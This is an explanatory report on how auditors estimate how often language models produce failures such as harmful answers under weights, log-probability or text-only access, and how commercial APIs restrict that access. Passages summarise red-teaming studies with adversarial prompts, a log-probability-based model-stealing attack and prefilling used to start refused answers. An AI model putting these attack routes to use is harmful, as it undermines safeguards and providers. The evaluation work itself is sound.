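# What black-box investigators can recover about AI failure probabilities without weights or full log-probabilities

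## Failure probability and the levels of access

The failure probability of an AI system is the chance that it produces an output that counts as a failure, given a stated input and settings. Investigators mostly need this number after something has gone wrong. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots and AI agents, choose their words partly at random, so the same question sent twice can produce a harmless answer and then a harmful one. A transcript of the harmful answer shows that the failure was possible, but not how likely it was. Routine testing should have caught a one-in-ten failure but would almost certainly have missed a one-in-a-million failure.

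A developer can often compute or closely estimate a failure probability because it has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Regulators, courts, customers and outside researchers rarely have them. They use an API, an interface for sending text to a model on the company's servers, and get back text, sometimes with a few probabilities. How much they can recover depends on what the API returns and which probability they want to estimate.

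### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 1, one of Meta's early models, has 32,000 of them. Given all the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. For a token v with logit z(v):

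P(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T), summed over all tokens u

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. T is the temperature, which scales those differences. The software draws one token at random according to the resulting probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation until it draws a token that marks the end.

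In an invented example, a shop's refund assistant should decline any refund requested more than 30 days after purchase, and its instructions are to open each reply with "Approved" or "Declined". A customer requests a refund on day 45. At the first position of the reply, "Declined" has a logit of 14.21 and "Approved" has 5.00. All other tokens together hold less than 1 percent of the probability, and each of them also leads to a refusal. The gap of 9.21 makes "Approved" about 10,000 times less likely than "Declined", because e^9.21 is about 10,000. The first token decides the outcome, so the failure probability at temperature 1 is about 1 in 10,000. Its natural logarithm, the log-probability, is about −9.21.

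A failure probability means very little without the sampling settings, because it changes with them. At temperature T = 0.5 the gap doubles, and the odds of "Approved" against "Declined" drop to 1 in 100 million. At T = 2 they rise to 1 in 100. At T = 0 the software always takes the top token (greedy decoding), so the assistant declines every time. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that under greedy decoding one continuation has probability 1 and every other has probability 0. Some systems also sample from only the k most likely tokens, which sets the probability of every other token to exactly zero.

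Randomness also makes a single re-run of an incident weak evidence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request sampled at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent. An automated judge scored the answers, and even a judge with very few false alarms will flag something in 10,000 draws. The 74 percent may therefore be too high, but the gap is still far too wide for one clean re-run to be reassuring.

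### Three questions that look alike

"How likely was this?" can mean at least three things:

- **Exact text:** how likely was the system to produce the very words in the transcript?
- **Any failure on that input:** how likely was it to produce some answer of the kind that counts as a failure?
- **Failure rate in use:** across all the inputs that users send, how often does the system fail?

The exact text is the easiest to write down. If x is the input and y₁, y₂, …, yₘ are the tokens of the output, the chain rule of probability gives

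P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. In practice, people add log-probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the factors and avoids very small numbers. With the weights, an investigator can compute every factor in a single pass of the text through the model, without sampling until the text appears. The 2025 paper *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* uses this method and treats the computed probability as equal to the text's frequency over many repeated runs.

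But the probability of the exact text is usually the wrong thing to ask about, because long texts are improbable whatever they contain. An ordinary 200-token reply in which every token had probability 0.8 has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. A company could truthfully quote a number like that for any incident, but it wouldn't measure how often the system fails.

What an investigator normally wants is the total over the failure set F, meaning all the outputs that count as the failure:

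p(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over all y in F

Suppose the refund assistant wrote "Approved. I have sent the full amount back to your card", and the words after "Approved" had a combined probability of 0.02. The exact text then had a probability of 2 in a million, while the failure had a probability of 1 in 10,000, fifty times higher. The difference can be large even when F contains only near-copies of one text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model continued it word for word with probability 0.1431. Adding two slightly different versions brought the total to 0.3579, which is a lower bound because other near-copies would add to it.

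For most failures, the full sum has too many terms to compute. For a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. The set of all answers that a judge would call harmful is even larger and has no precise definition. The refund example avoids this problem because the first token determines whether the answer is a failure. The probabilities of all possible continuations after "Approved" add up to 1, so the sum over the failure set equals the probability of "Approved".

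A conditional probability overstates risk if it is read as an unconditional one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured the risk of dangerous chemical instructions in three ways: the probability of one fixed sentence, the probability of a key word given the earlier part of that sentence, and the share of sampled answers that contained the key word. The first two take one pass each, but the key-word probability is higher because it assumes that the model has already written the earlier part of the sentence. It describes a real risk only where an attacker can write the opening of the model's answer. In all other cases, it has to be multiplied by the probability that the model writes that opening itself.

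The failure rate in use is an average over inputs. If D(x) is the share of use that input x accounts for and p(x) is the probability of failure on that input, the rate is Σ D(x) p(x). In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) run their models at temperature 0, so only the choice of input is random. A system that always fails on one input in a million has the same failure rate as a system that fails once in a million runs on every input. The difference matters to an investigator because, on the input from the incident, the first system fails with probability 1 and the second with probability one in a million.

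The failure probability for one input is also a poor guide to the probability for similar inputs. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests 25 times each without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure probability rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19 in the worst rewording. The exact ratio is unreliable because it uses the most extreme of 25 results and because an estimate below one in a million is hard to check by brute force. These problems are less likely to explain a shift of several orders of magnitude. An investigator who paraphrases the customer's message, or leaves out part of the conversation, may therefore be measuring a different probability.

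If a system receives a million queries a day, each with a failure probability p of one in a million, it fails once a day on average, and the chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63 percent. At that volume, a rare failure happening to someone is unsurprising and isn't evidence that p was high.

### What each level of access allows

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access into black-box (send inputs, read outputs), grey-box (some view of the internals, including logits and log-probabilities) and white-box (full access). For failure probabilities, it helps to split grey-box access in two, because an API that reports log-probabilities for every token in the vocabulary is much more useful than one that reports them only for the k most likely tokens (top-k log-probabilities).

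| Access | Exact text | Any failure on that input | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact, in one pass | Exact if a few known tokens decide the outcome; otherwise an estimate, with the widest choice of methods | Estimate from a sample of real inputs |
| All log-probabilities | Exact, if the investigator can supply the text or its prefixes | As above, without methods that alter the model's internals | As above |
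| Top-k log-probabilities | Exact if every token of the text made the list; otherwise an upper limit | Exact if the deciding tokens made the list; otherwise a limit or a count | Estimate from a sample of real inputs, partly by counting |
| Text only | Counting, which is hopeless for most long texts | Counting | Counting over a sample of real inputs |

The top-k row has an upper limit because a token missing from the list can't be more probable than the least probable token on it. In the row above, a prefix is the part of an output already written, which the model continues.

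No row supplies the real inputs, which are in the deployer's records. The term "grey-box" can be confusing here, because *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for an investigator who holds the deployment's logs, system prompts and tool records but not the weights. A shop that rents its refund assistant from a model provider may have all of those records and never see a log-probability, while an outside researcher may see log-probabilities and have none of the logs. The shop knows what x was, but the researcher can only measure p(x) for an x that might be wrong. An investigation needs both kinds of access, although only the kind that Charnock and colleagues describe changes the calculation.

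Outside investigators can't count on getting weights or full log-probabilities. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties often get only black-box API access, and even that is at the developer's discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses one advantage of text-only access, which is that repeated queries to a system show how it behaves in practice. A probability computed from the weights describes only the model. If the deployed product puts a filter between the model and the customer, even an exact figure for the model may not be the product's failure probability.

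### What counting costs

Plain sampling means running the same input n times and dividing the number of failures by n. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats each run as a coin toss whose failure probability p depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature. Score a failure as 1 and anything else as 0. A single run then has variance p(1−p), and the average of n independent runs has variance p(1−p)/n. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is the square root:

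standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

For rare failures the absolute error is misleading. An error of 0.001 is excellent if p is 0.3 and useless if p is 0.0001. So divide by p to get the relative error ε, and solve for n:

ε = √((1−p)/(np)), hence n = (1−p)/(pε²) ≈ 1/(pε²) when p is small

By the same formula, np, the expected number of failures in the sample, has to reach about 1/ε². For a relative error of 10 percent, an investigator needs to see about 100 failures, however rare they are. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, as with the refund assistant, that takes about a million runs. Accepting a relative error of 50 percent reduces that to 40,000 runs, which would be accurate enough for many investigations because the dispute is about orders of magnitude.

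Seeing the failure once takes fewer runs. The chance of missing it in n runs is (1−p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at roughly n = 3/p.

| Failure probability | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 900 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 100 million |

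When p is far below 1/n, the count is nearly always zero, so the average can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰, as Wu and Hilton note. A zero count still supports an upper confidence bound. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. In that range, the formula requires between ten million and a hundred billion runs for 10 percent relative error.

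All of this assumes that runs are independent. Broadwater warns that repeated outputs from a deployed service may be correlated, for instance because of shared state or temporary effects on the provider's servers. If the correlation is positive, a million runs provide less information than a million independent runs would, and the true error is larger than the formula gives.

Log-probabilities are valuable because they can give an investigator the failure probability without counting failures. If the API reported the log-probability of "Approved" at the first position, under the settings in force during the incident, one call would return −9.21 and the investigator could skip the million runs.

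## What commercial APIs show and what they withhold

Investigators can't get log-probabilities from OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out in November 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* instructs developers to leave log-probabilities and temperature out of their requests, so investigators get only text and have to count failures. Some of OpenAI's other models may still return log-probabilities, but only with reasoning switched off. Recent Claude models from Anthropic have also lost settings, according to developers and companies that build on them.

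### The settings that matter

OpenAI's main interface, the Responses API, returns log-probabilities with the text the model generates. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, each token comes with its own log-probability and a list of k likely alternatives with theirs. OpenAI caps k at 20.

Logit bias makes chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, accepts values from −100 to 100. According to an OpenAI help page, a token almost never appears at −100, and the model picks nothing else at 100. Even a bias of 1 multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7. In the refund example, adding 9.21 to the logit of "Approved" would make it as likely as "Declined". A bias like this could bring a token that is too rare for the top-k list onto it.

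Control of the temperature lets an investigator reproduce the incident's setting, or raise it until a rare token is common enough to observe.

Scoring returns the probability of every token in a transcript the investigator submits. Prefilling, in which the model continues from a supplied prefix, lets the investigator sample many endings from the point where a long run began to go wrong. Sending a complete earlier reply doesn't normally work, because the model treats it as a finished turn and starts a new one.

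### The position in late November 2026

Support differs between models from the same company, particularly newer reasoning models, as OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns. In the table, "reasoning off" means OpenAI's reasoning effort setting is "none", so the model answers without first writing hidden reasoning. A question mark means the current status is unconfirmed.

| Models | Log-probabilities | Logit bias | Temperature | Scoring supplied text | Continuing a supplied prefix |
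|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No | ? | Fixed | No | ? |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Implied with reasoning off; largest k ? | ? | Implied adjustable with reasoning off | ? | ? |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | With reasoning off; k of 20 in a user's test of GPT-5.4 | ? | Adjustable with reasoning off | ? | ? |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude 5 Sonnet | ? | ? | Fixed (secondhand) | ? | ? (secondhand: no on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) |
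| Google: Gemini | ? (no for Gemini 2.0 Flash through the OpenAI-compatible interface) | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The Google entry comes from a forum thread, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*. A user, Jiri_Podivin, got an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply was that this interface didn't support them yet. The exchange covers only that interface, and Google's native one did have a setting for log-probabilities in 2025.

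In 2025, DeepSeek's API resembled OpenAI's. Its chat model returned up to 20 log-probabilities per token, and its reasoning model rejected requests for them. DeepSeek and Mistral also let callers supply the opening of a reply. Newer models may behave differently, so these settings are only a guide to what is worth testing.

### How access narrowed

OpenAI's early completions API had an option called echo, which returned the prompt along with the continuation. Callers could combine it with log-probabilities to get the probability of any text they supplied. OpenAI ended that combination in 2023. Outsiders could still see the probability of text the model generated, but they could no longer submit an incident transcript and get its probability in one call.

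The next restrictions followed an attack by Carlini and colleagues, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They used ordinary API queries to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under 20 dollars, by combining log-probabilities with logit bias. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs afterwards, and OpenAI restricted the use of the two features together. This also hindered investigators, because the same combination can reveal the probability of a token outside the top-k list.

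The restriction is broader for reasoning models. A participant in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that no reasoning model has offered log-probabilities since OpenAI's first, o1-preview, in 2024. The developer who started the thread had used log-probabilities to judge how confident a system was in its answers, but had to stop requesting them after switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini.

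OpenAI then partly restored access to log-probabilities. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, introduced a reasoning effort setting of "none", and users found that the model returned log-probabilities in that mode. OpenAI documented the same behavior for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but it didn't work reliably. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user's tests of GPT-5.1 succeeded with up to five alternatives per token, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error once the user requested two. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

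Those tests are informal, but they show how easily an investigator could misread a failed request. An error stating that the model doesn't support log-probabilities is a refusal, while a server error may be a temporary fault. A normal answer with no log-probabilities may only mean that the request was incomplete. In the tests, this happened when the request set k but left out the separate option to include log-probabilities.

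The settings available to users varied across GPT-6 releases. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September without log-probabilities or custom temperatures. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September, and both let users turn reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week later, doesn't allow this. GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October, does, but neither GPT-6.2 model does. The option to turn reasoning off is still available on some cheaper models but no longer on the most capable ones.

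It is still uncertain whether GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probabilities, temperature and top_p (which limits sampling to the likeliest tokens) when reasoning effort is anything other than "none". This suggests that all three work when it is "none", and the same rule covers GPT-6.1 Terra. But the guide doesn't say so explicitly, and the trouble with GPT-5.2 is a reason not to assume it. One test call to each model would show whether it returns log-probabilities that day. GPT-5.6, from July 2026, is similarly uncertain. An earlier version of the guide lists "none" among that model's reasoning settings but doesn't mention log-probabilities in its migration advice for the model.

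Anthropic's restrictions concern how callers control sampling. The earliest appear in its *Release Notes* (2025) for 5 August 2025, which state that Claude Opus 4.1 accepts either temperature or top_p, but not both, and in its migration advice for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gives the same rule and warns that requests with both will fail.

The evidence for what followed is secondhand and comes from the *Model Migration Guide*, which circulates in a third-party software package. The guide reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reject prefilled replies. It recommends using other features instead, most often one that constrains the output format. That feature can replace prefilling for a developer who wants structured data, but it doesn't let an investigator resume a reply from a chosen word.

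Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April 2026 (Kim, *Claude Opus 4.7*). OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, reports that the model no longer supports temperature, top_p or top_k, the last of which limits sampling to a fixed number of tokens. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same for Claude 5 Sonnet, a later model. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer who had worked through Anthropic's migration guide also reports the removal, and adds that setting any value other than the default causes an error. OpenRouter instead ignores the values and returns an answer, so an investigator who sets the temperature to 0 through OpenRouter could mistake ordinary random samples for greedy decoding.

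### Why providers withhold probabilities

OpenAI's changelog lists the loss of log-probabilities among the changes to consider when moving to GPT-6 Astra, without giving a reason. When OpenAI launched o1 in 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning as reasons for hiding that reasoning. These don't directly explain why the probabilities of the visible answer are missing too.

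The best-supported inference is that companies restrict log-probabilities to prevent model stealing. The 2024 attack used log-probabilities and logit bias, and OpenAI and Google restricted access after learning of it. Log-probabilities also help with distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. A list of 20 alternative tokens teaches the imitator more per query than a single sampled token, because it includes the probability the original model assigned to each. A company that spends heavily on training has an obvious motive to prevent this.

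That motive explains the other restrictions less well. Someone can distil a model from plain text, and fixing the temperature does little to stop it. Providers may have removed the temperature setting because reasoning models work best at the settings used in training, or because fewer settings are easier to support. The server errors in the GPT-5 tests look more like poor maintenance than a deliberate defence. Anthropic may have removed prefilling because an attacker can use it to start a harmful answer that the model would otherwise refuse to begin, but this too is an inference.

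OpenAI may also withhold log-probabilities to keep its models' hidden reasoning private. The probability of each visible token depends on the hidden text before it, so log-probabilities could reveal something about that reasoning. A participant in the forum thread on GPT-5 theorizes that OpenAI was already altering the reported probabilities to conceal information about special tokens and eventually dropped the feature, but gives no evidence for this.

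### What outside researchers lose

The loss is largest for rare failures. Estimating the refund assistant's failure probability takes a million runs, which could be expensive if it ran on GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI bills hidden reasoning as output, and a reply can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. At the model's launch price of 10 dollars per million output tokens, the reasoning alone for a million runs would cost 3,000 dollars at 300 tokens per run and 200,000 dollars at 20,000 tokens per run.

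Switching reasoning off to get log-probabilities may not help. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna use medium reasoning effort by default. If the shop kept that default, the incident happened with reasoning on, and a log-probability obtained with reasoning off applies to a different configuration. It might be higher or lower than the probability under investigation, and investigators can't tell which from the number alone.

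Even a correct log-probability can imply the wrong failure rate if the provider discards unlikely tokens before sampling. A sample response in Cloudflare's *GPT-5.6 Sol* shows top_p at 0.98. At that setting, the software adds tokens from most to least likely until their combined probability reaches 98 percent, then discards the rest. In the refund example, "Declined" alone exceeds 98 percent, so "Approved" could never appear at the first position. If the API calculated log-probabilities before the cut, it would still report about −9.21 for "Approved", implying a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 when the true rate was zero. A forum user reports that top_p is fixed at 0.98 on earlier GPT-5 models. Neither source shows whether the API calculates log-probabilities before or after the cut.

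Fixed settings do leave the investigator with one fewer unknown to reconstruct, because when a model doesn't accept a custom temperature, the deployer couldn't have changed it either.

Replaying a conversation has also become harder. Starting with GPT-6.2, the Responses API discards reasoning from earlier turns if someone edits the history or the request comes from a different end user or organisation. An investigator who replays a customer's conversation from a separate account therefore can't restore everything the model had in its context when it failed. OpenAI warns that answer quality can decline without this reasoning, so losing it may also change how often the system fails.

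The studies by Angell and colleagues and by Cooper and colleagues used models with public weights. API restrictions prevent outsiders from repeating the calculations on GPT-6.2 Astra, so conclusions about rare failures in commercial models like it depend on counting failures in sampled outputs or on the provider's own figures.

A provider can protect its model from theft and still share log-probabilities with some users. The attacks depend on large numbers of queries or on combining particular features, whereas an investigator may need only a few hundred log-probabilities for one incident. OpenAI already vets organisations for access to specialised models, such as GPT-6 Rosalind for life sciences research. It could similarly give approved investigators log-probabilities with a limit on queries, though whether they have a legal or contractual right to them is a separate question. The provider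 would still have to trust investigators with information that could help a competitor. Investigators would also have to take the provider's word that the probabilities came from the system that failed.

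## Reading failure probabilities from the top few log-probabilities

A top-k list gives some failure probabilities directly and puts an upper limit on others. The easiest case is a failure that one token decides. If "Approved" is among the 20 most likely tokens at the first position of the refund assistant's reply, one call gives the failure probability.

Usually more than one token leads to the failure. A vocabulary may hold "Approved", "approved" and "APPROVED" as separate tokens, and the investigator has to add up their probabilities. A fragment such as "App" could also begin "Apparently", so the investigator has to multiply its probability by the probability that the rest of "Approved" follows before adding it to the total.

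### When the failing token isn't on the list

Call the probability of the last token on the list p_k, and call everything the list leaves over R, which is 1 minus the sum of the listed probabilities. A missing token can't be likelier than the last one on the list, and it can't hold more than R. If m missing tokens would all cause the failure, their combined probability is at most the smaller of the two limits:

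P(any of the m tokens) ≤ min(m × p_k, R)

Suppose the 20th token has a probability of 0.000002 and the top 20 tokens together hold 0.99995. If "Approved" is missing from the list, its probability is at most 0.000002, or 1 in 500,000. If three spellings count as failures and all are missing, their combined probability is at most 0.000006. All missing tokens together hold at most R = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000, so R is the limit to use for 25 or more missing spellings.

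p_k is a more reliable limit than R. R is a small difference between two numbers close to 1, so an error of 0.00005 in the probability of "Declined" could double R or reduce it to zero. An error of 0.01 in the log-probability of the 20th token changes p_k by only 1 percent. An investigator who can name the failing tokens should therefore rely on p_k.

An upper limit can settle a dispute over whether the failure was rarer than 1 in 100,000. It can't show that the failure was possible at all, since a missing token might have a probability of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹⁵. If the provider allows logit bias, the investigator may be able to use it to push the token onto the list and get a value instead of a limit.

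### From one token to a whole text

By the chain rule, the probability of a longer failure is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. These probabilities are hard to get because an API reports log-probabilities only at the positions the model has just generated. The refund assistant nearly always begins with "Declined", so the later lists cover only ways to continue a refusal. The investigator learns the probability of "Approved", but not of a longer failure such as "I have sent the full amount back to your card".

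To get the remaining factors, the investigator has to supply "Approved" as the start of the reply, read the next list of log-probabilities, add the next token of the transcript, and repeat. This takes at most one call per token, and fewer if the model's own continuation matches part of the transcript. The API must both return log-probabilities and accept supplied prefixes, as DeepSeek's did in 2025. Telling the model in the prompt to begin with "Approved" doesn't work, because it changes the input and therefore the probability.

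Without supplied prefixes, the product of the known factors is still an upper limit, because each missing factor is at most 1. If a token isn't on its list, using p_k as its factor also keeps the product an upper limit.

Measuring a text's probability along a single token sequence may also miss part of it, because a model can produce the same characters from different tokens. It can write "Approved" as one token, for instance, or as "App" and "roved". *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) notes that the probability of a text is the sum over all such sequences, so a single sequence gives only a lower bound. An early result found that the unusual sequences contribute a negligible share, but later work concluded the opposite.

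### Bounds from a partly explored tree

Most failures cover many possible texts. All possible replies form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and each prefix has a probability given by the chain rule. Nobody can explore the whole tree, but part of it is enough for bounds. The investigator expands likely prefixes, adds up the probability of the replies known to fail, does the same for the replies known to be safe, and leaves the rest unresolved:

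failing probability found ≤ p ≤ failing probability found + unresolved probability

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that the lower bound holds for any part of the tree. Different replies are mutually exclusive, so leaving some out can only lower the sum of their probabilities. The investigator can therefore guess which branches to explore, since a bad guess wastes calls but doesn't invalidate the bound.

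In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) built a program that always expands the most probable unresolved prefix. They illustrate it with a toy model that is asked for a list of all files in a folder and answers with a command. Any command containing "rm" (delete), "chmod" (change permissions) or the path of the system's password file counts as a failure. At the first position, "ls" has a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15, "rm" 0.12, "chmod" 0.05, "cat" 0.05, and an empty reply 0.03. The program stops when no unresolved prefix or reply has a probability above 0.08. By then it has computed next-token probabilities for eight prefixes and found three safe commands with a total probability of 0.58 and one failing command, "rm -rf /home", with a probability of 0.09. The remaining 0.33 is unresolved, so the failure probability lies between 0.09 and 0.42.

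Nothing written after "rm" can undo the toy failure, so the program can count "rm" and "chmod" as failures the moment they appear. This raises the lower bound to 0.17 and saves three of the eight computations. The shortcut is wrong for failures that a later sentence can reverse, such as an approval that the assistant corrects before it finishes the reply.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested the program on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used 300 adversarial prompts for each of three tasks: leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and writing toxic text. They called a prompt risky if the bounds proved a failure probability above 10 percent. On toxicity, the program proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did, with 4.4 times fewer computations.

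That comparison overstates the advantage of tree search. The sampling method added up the probabilities of the distinct replies it had seen instead of counting failures, and each 32-token reply is so improbable that the sum grows very slowly. For Gemma-3-12B, it used about 2,170 computations per prompt, enough for at least 67 replies. According to the tree bounds, the model's average failure probability on those prompts was at least 68 percent. An investigator who counted failures among 67 replies would usually see dozens, and could conclude with high confidence that the rate was above 10 percent. Tree search gives bounds that are certain, but few investigations need more than high confidence.

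Rare failures are harder, because the unresolved part shrinks slowly. Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the stopping threshold for one model, Qwen3-4B, and measured the average gap between the bounds:

| Stop when no unresolved prefix or reply exceeds | Insecure code: computations per prompt | Insecure code: gap | Toxicity: computations per prompt | Toxicity: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 82 | 0.268 |
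| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 561 | 0.224 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 4,068 | 0.178 |

A gap of 0.15 after 6,000 computations is too large to distinguish a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million. These replies had at most 32 tokens, and the method would do worse on longer ones. It did much better on email addresses, where the replies are short and a few of them hold most of the probability. For these, it needed 15 to 26 computations per prompt and left an average gap of at most 0.043.

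For a rare failure, the lower bound is more useful than the upper bound. Expanding the likeliest prefixes first is probably the wrong way to raise it, because nearly all of them lead to safe replies. Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal activations to steer the search towards harmful branches. Outsiders can't read those activations, but they could try branches taken from the incident transcript or from an open model's harmful answers. In a test by Wadhwa and colleagues on Gemma-3-12B, their own program proved 47 of 50 toxicity prompts risky, while the steered search proved 20 with the same budget. But that test covered failures with probabilities above 10 percent, where likely prefixes are a good place to search.

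Truncating to the top k tokens further widens the gap between the lower and upper bounds. Wadhwa and colleagues also had to truncate, because a full vocabulary gives each prefix more than 100,000 branches. Their program kept at most 500 tokens per prefix and treated the discarded probability as unresolved. That probability averaged 0.0015 for email addresses, 0.024 for insecure code and 0.018 for toxicity. The bounds stay valid, but further searching cannot make the gap smaller than the discarded probability.

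A list of 20 tokens can discard more. If each list leaves out r and the replies have L tokens, the discarded probability is

1 − (1 − r)^L ≈ L × r when L × r is small

With r = 0.00005, as in the earlier example, and replies of 100 tokens, that comes to about 0.005, so the upper bound on the failure probability can't fall below 1 in 200. This is 50 times the refund assistant's actual rate. The lower bound leaves out every failing reply that contains a token missing from the list for its position.

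Wadhwa and colleagues state that their method doesn't apply to models behind an API, because it needs the next-token distributions. This restriction seems too strict for an API that returns top-k lists and continues supplied prefixes, since their truncation shows how to keep the bounds valid with partial lists. The lower bound might then be useful, though the upper bound often wouldn't be.

### Averaging probabilities instead of counting failures

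Investigators who can't supply prefixes can still use the lists from ordinary sampled replies. Suppose the refund assistant restates the purchase date before it gives its verdict. The text before the verdict differs from run to run, so no single list contains the failure probability. But each run's list at the verdict position shows how likely "Approved" was after that run's opening. Conditional averaging averages those probabilities across runs, whatever verdict the model wrote.

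Let H be the text before the verdict, let g(H) be the probability of a failing verdict after H, and let F be 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The average is right in expectation, because averaging the failure probability over all openings gives the overall failure probability:

E[g(H)] = E[P(F = 1 | H)] = P(F = 1) = p

Its variance can't exceed that of counting, which is p(1 − p), or p − p², per run. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so g(H)² ≤ g(H), and therefore

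Var(g(H)) = E[g(H)²] − p² ≤ E[g(H)] − p² = p − p² = Var(F)

The two are equal only if g(H) is always 0 or 1, meaning that the opening has already settled the verdict.

Conditional averaging can require far fewer runs than counting. Suppose the assistant restates the date correctly in 99 percent of runs and then approves with probability 0.00001. In the other 1 percent it gets the date wrong and approves with probability 0.00901. The overall failure probability is again 1 in 10,000. The variance per run is about 0.0001 for counting and about 0.0000008 for conditional averaging, which is 125 times smaller. Conditional averaging therefore reaches a relative error of 10 percent in about 8,000 runs, instead of the million that counting needs.

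If the assistant instead gets the date wrong only once in 10,000 runs but then always approves, the failure probability is the same and the gain is zero. A sample of 2,000 runs would probably contain no wrong date, so every g(H) would be close to zero and the calculated error would be misleadingly small. Conditional averaging removes only the randomness of the last step, so an investigator still needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one wrong date.

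If the failing tokens are missing from some of the lists, the investigator can compute two averages, one that assigns the missing tokens zero probability and one that assigns them the upper limit min(m × p_k, R). The failure probability lies between the two averages, apart from sampling error.

The guarantee covers one replacement per run, at one position. If a failure can happen anywhere in a reply, an investigator can add up the probability of failing at the next token over all positions. The sum is still right on average, but its variance can be higher than that of counting failures. For example, if a reply fails at the first token half the time and otherwise always fails at the second, every run fails, so counting gives exactly 1 with no variance. The sum is 0.5 when the reply fails at the first token and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 when it fails at the second, so it averages to 1 but is off by 0.5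 in every run.

Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, found this problem in an earlier proof about KL divergence, a measure of how much the outputs of two models differ. In their tests, the summed version had higher variance than plain sampling on 1.5 percent of 4,096 prompts. Their remedy is a weighted mixture of the two estimates. With the best weight, the mixture is never worse than counting, but the weight has to be estimated from other runs to avoid bias.

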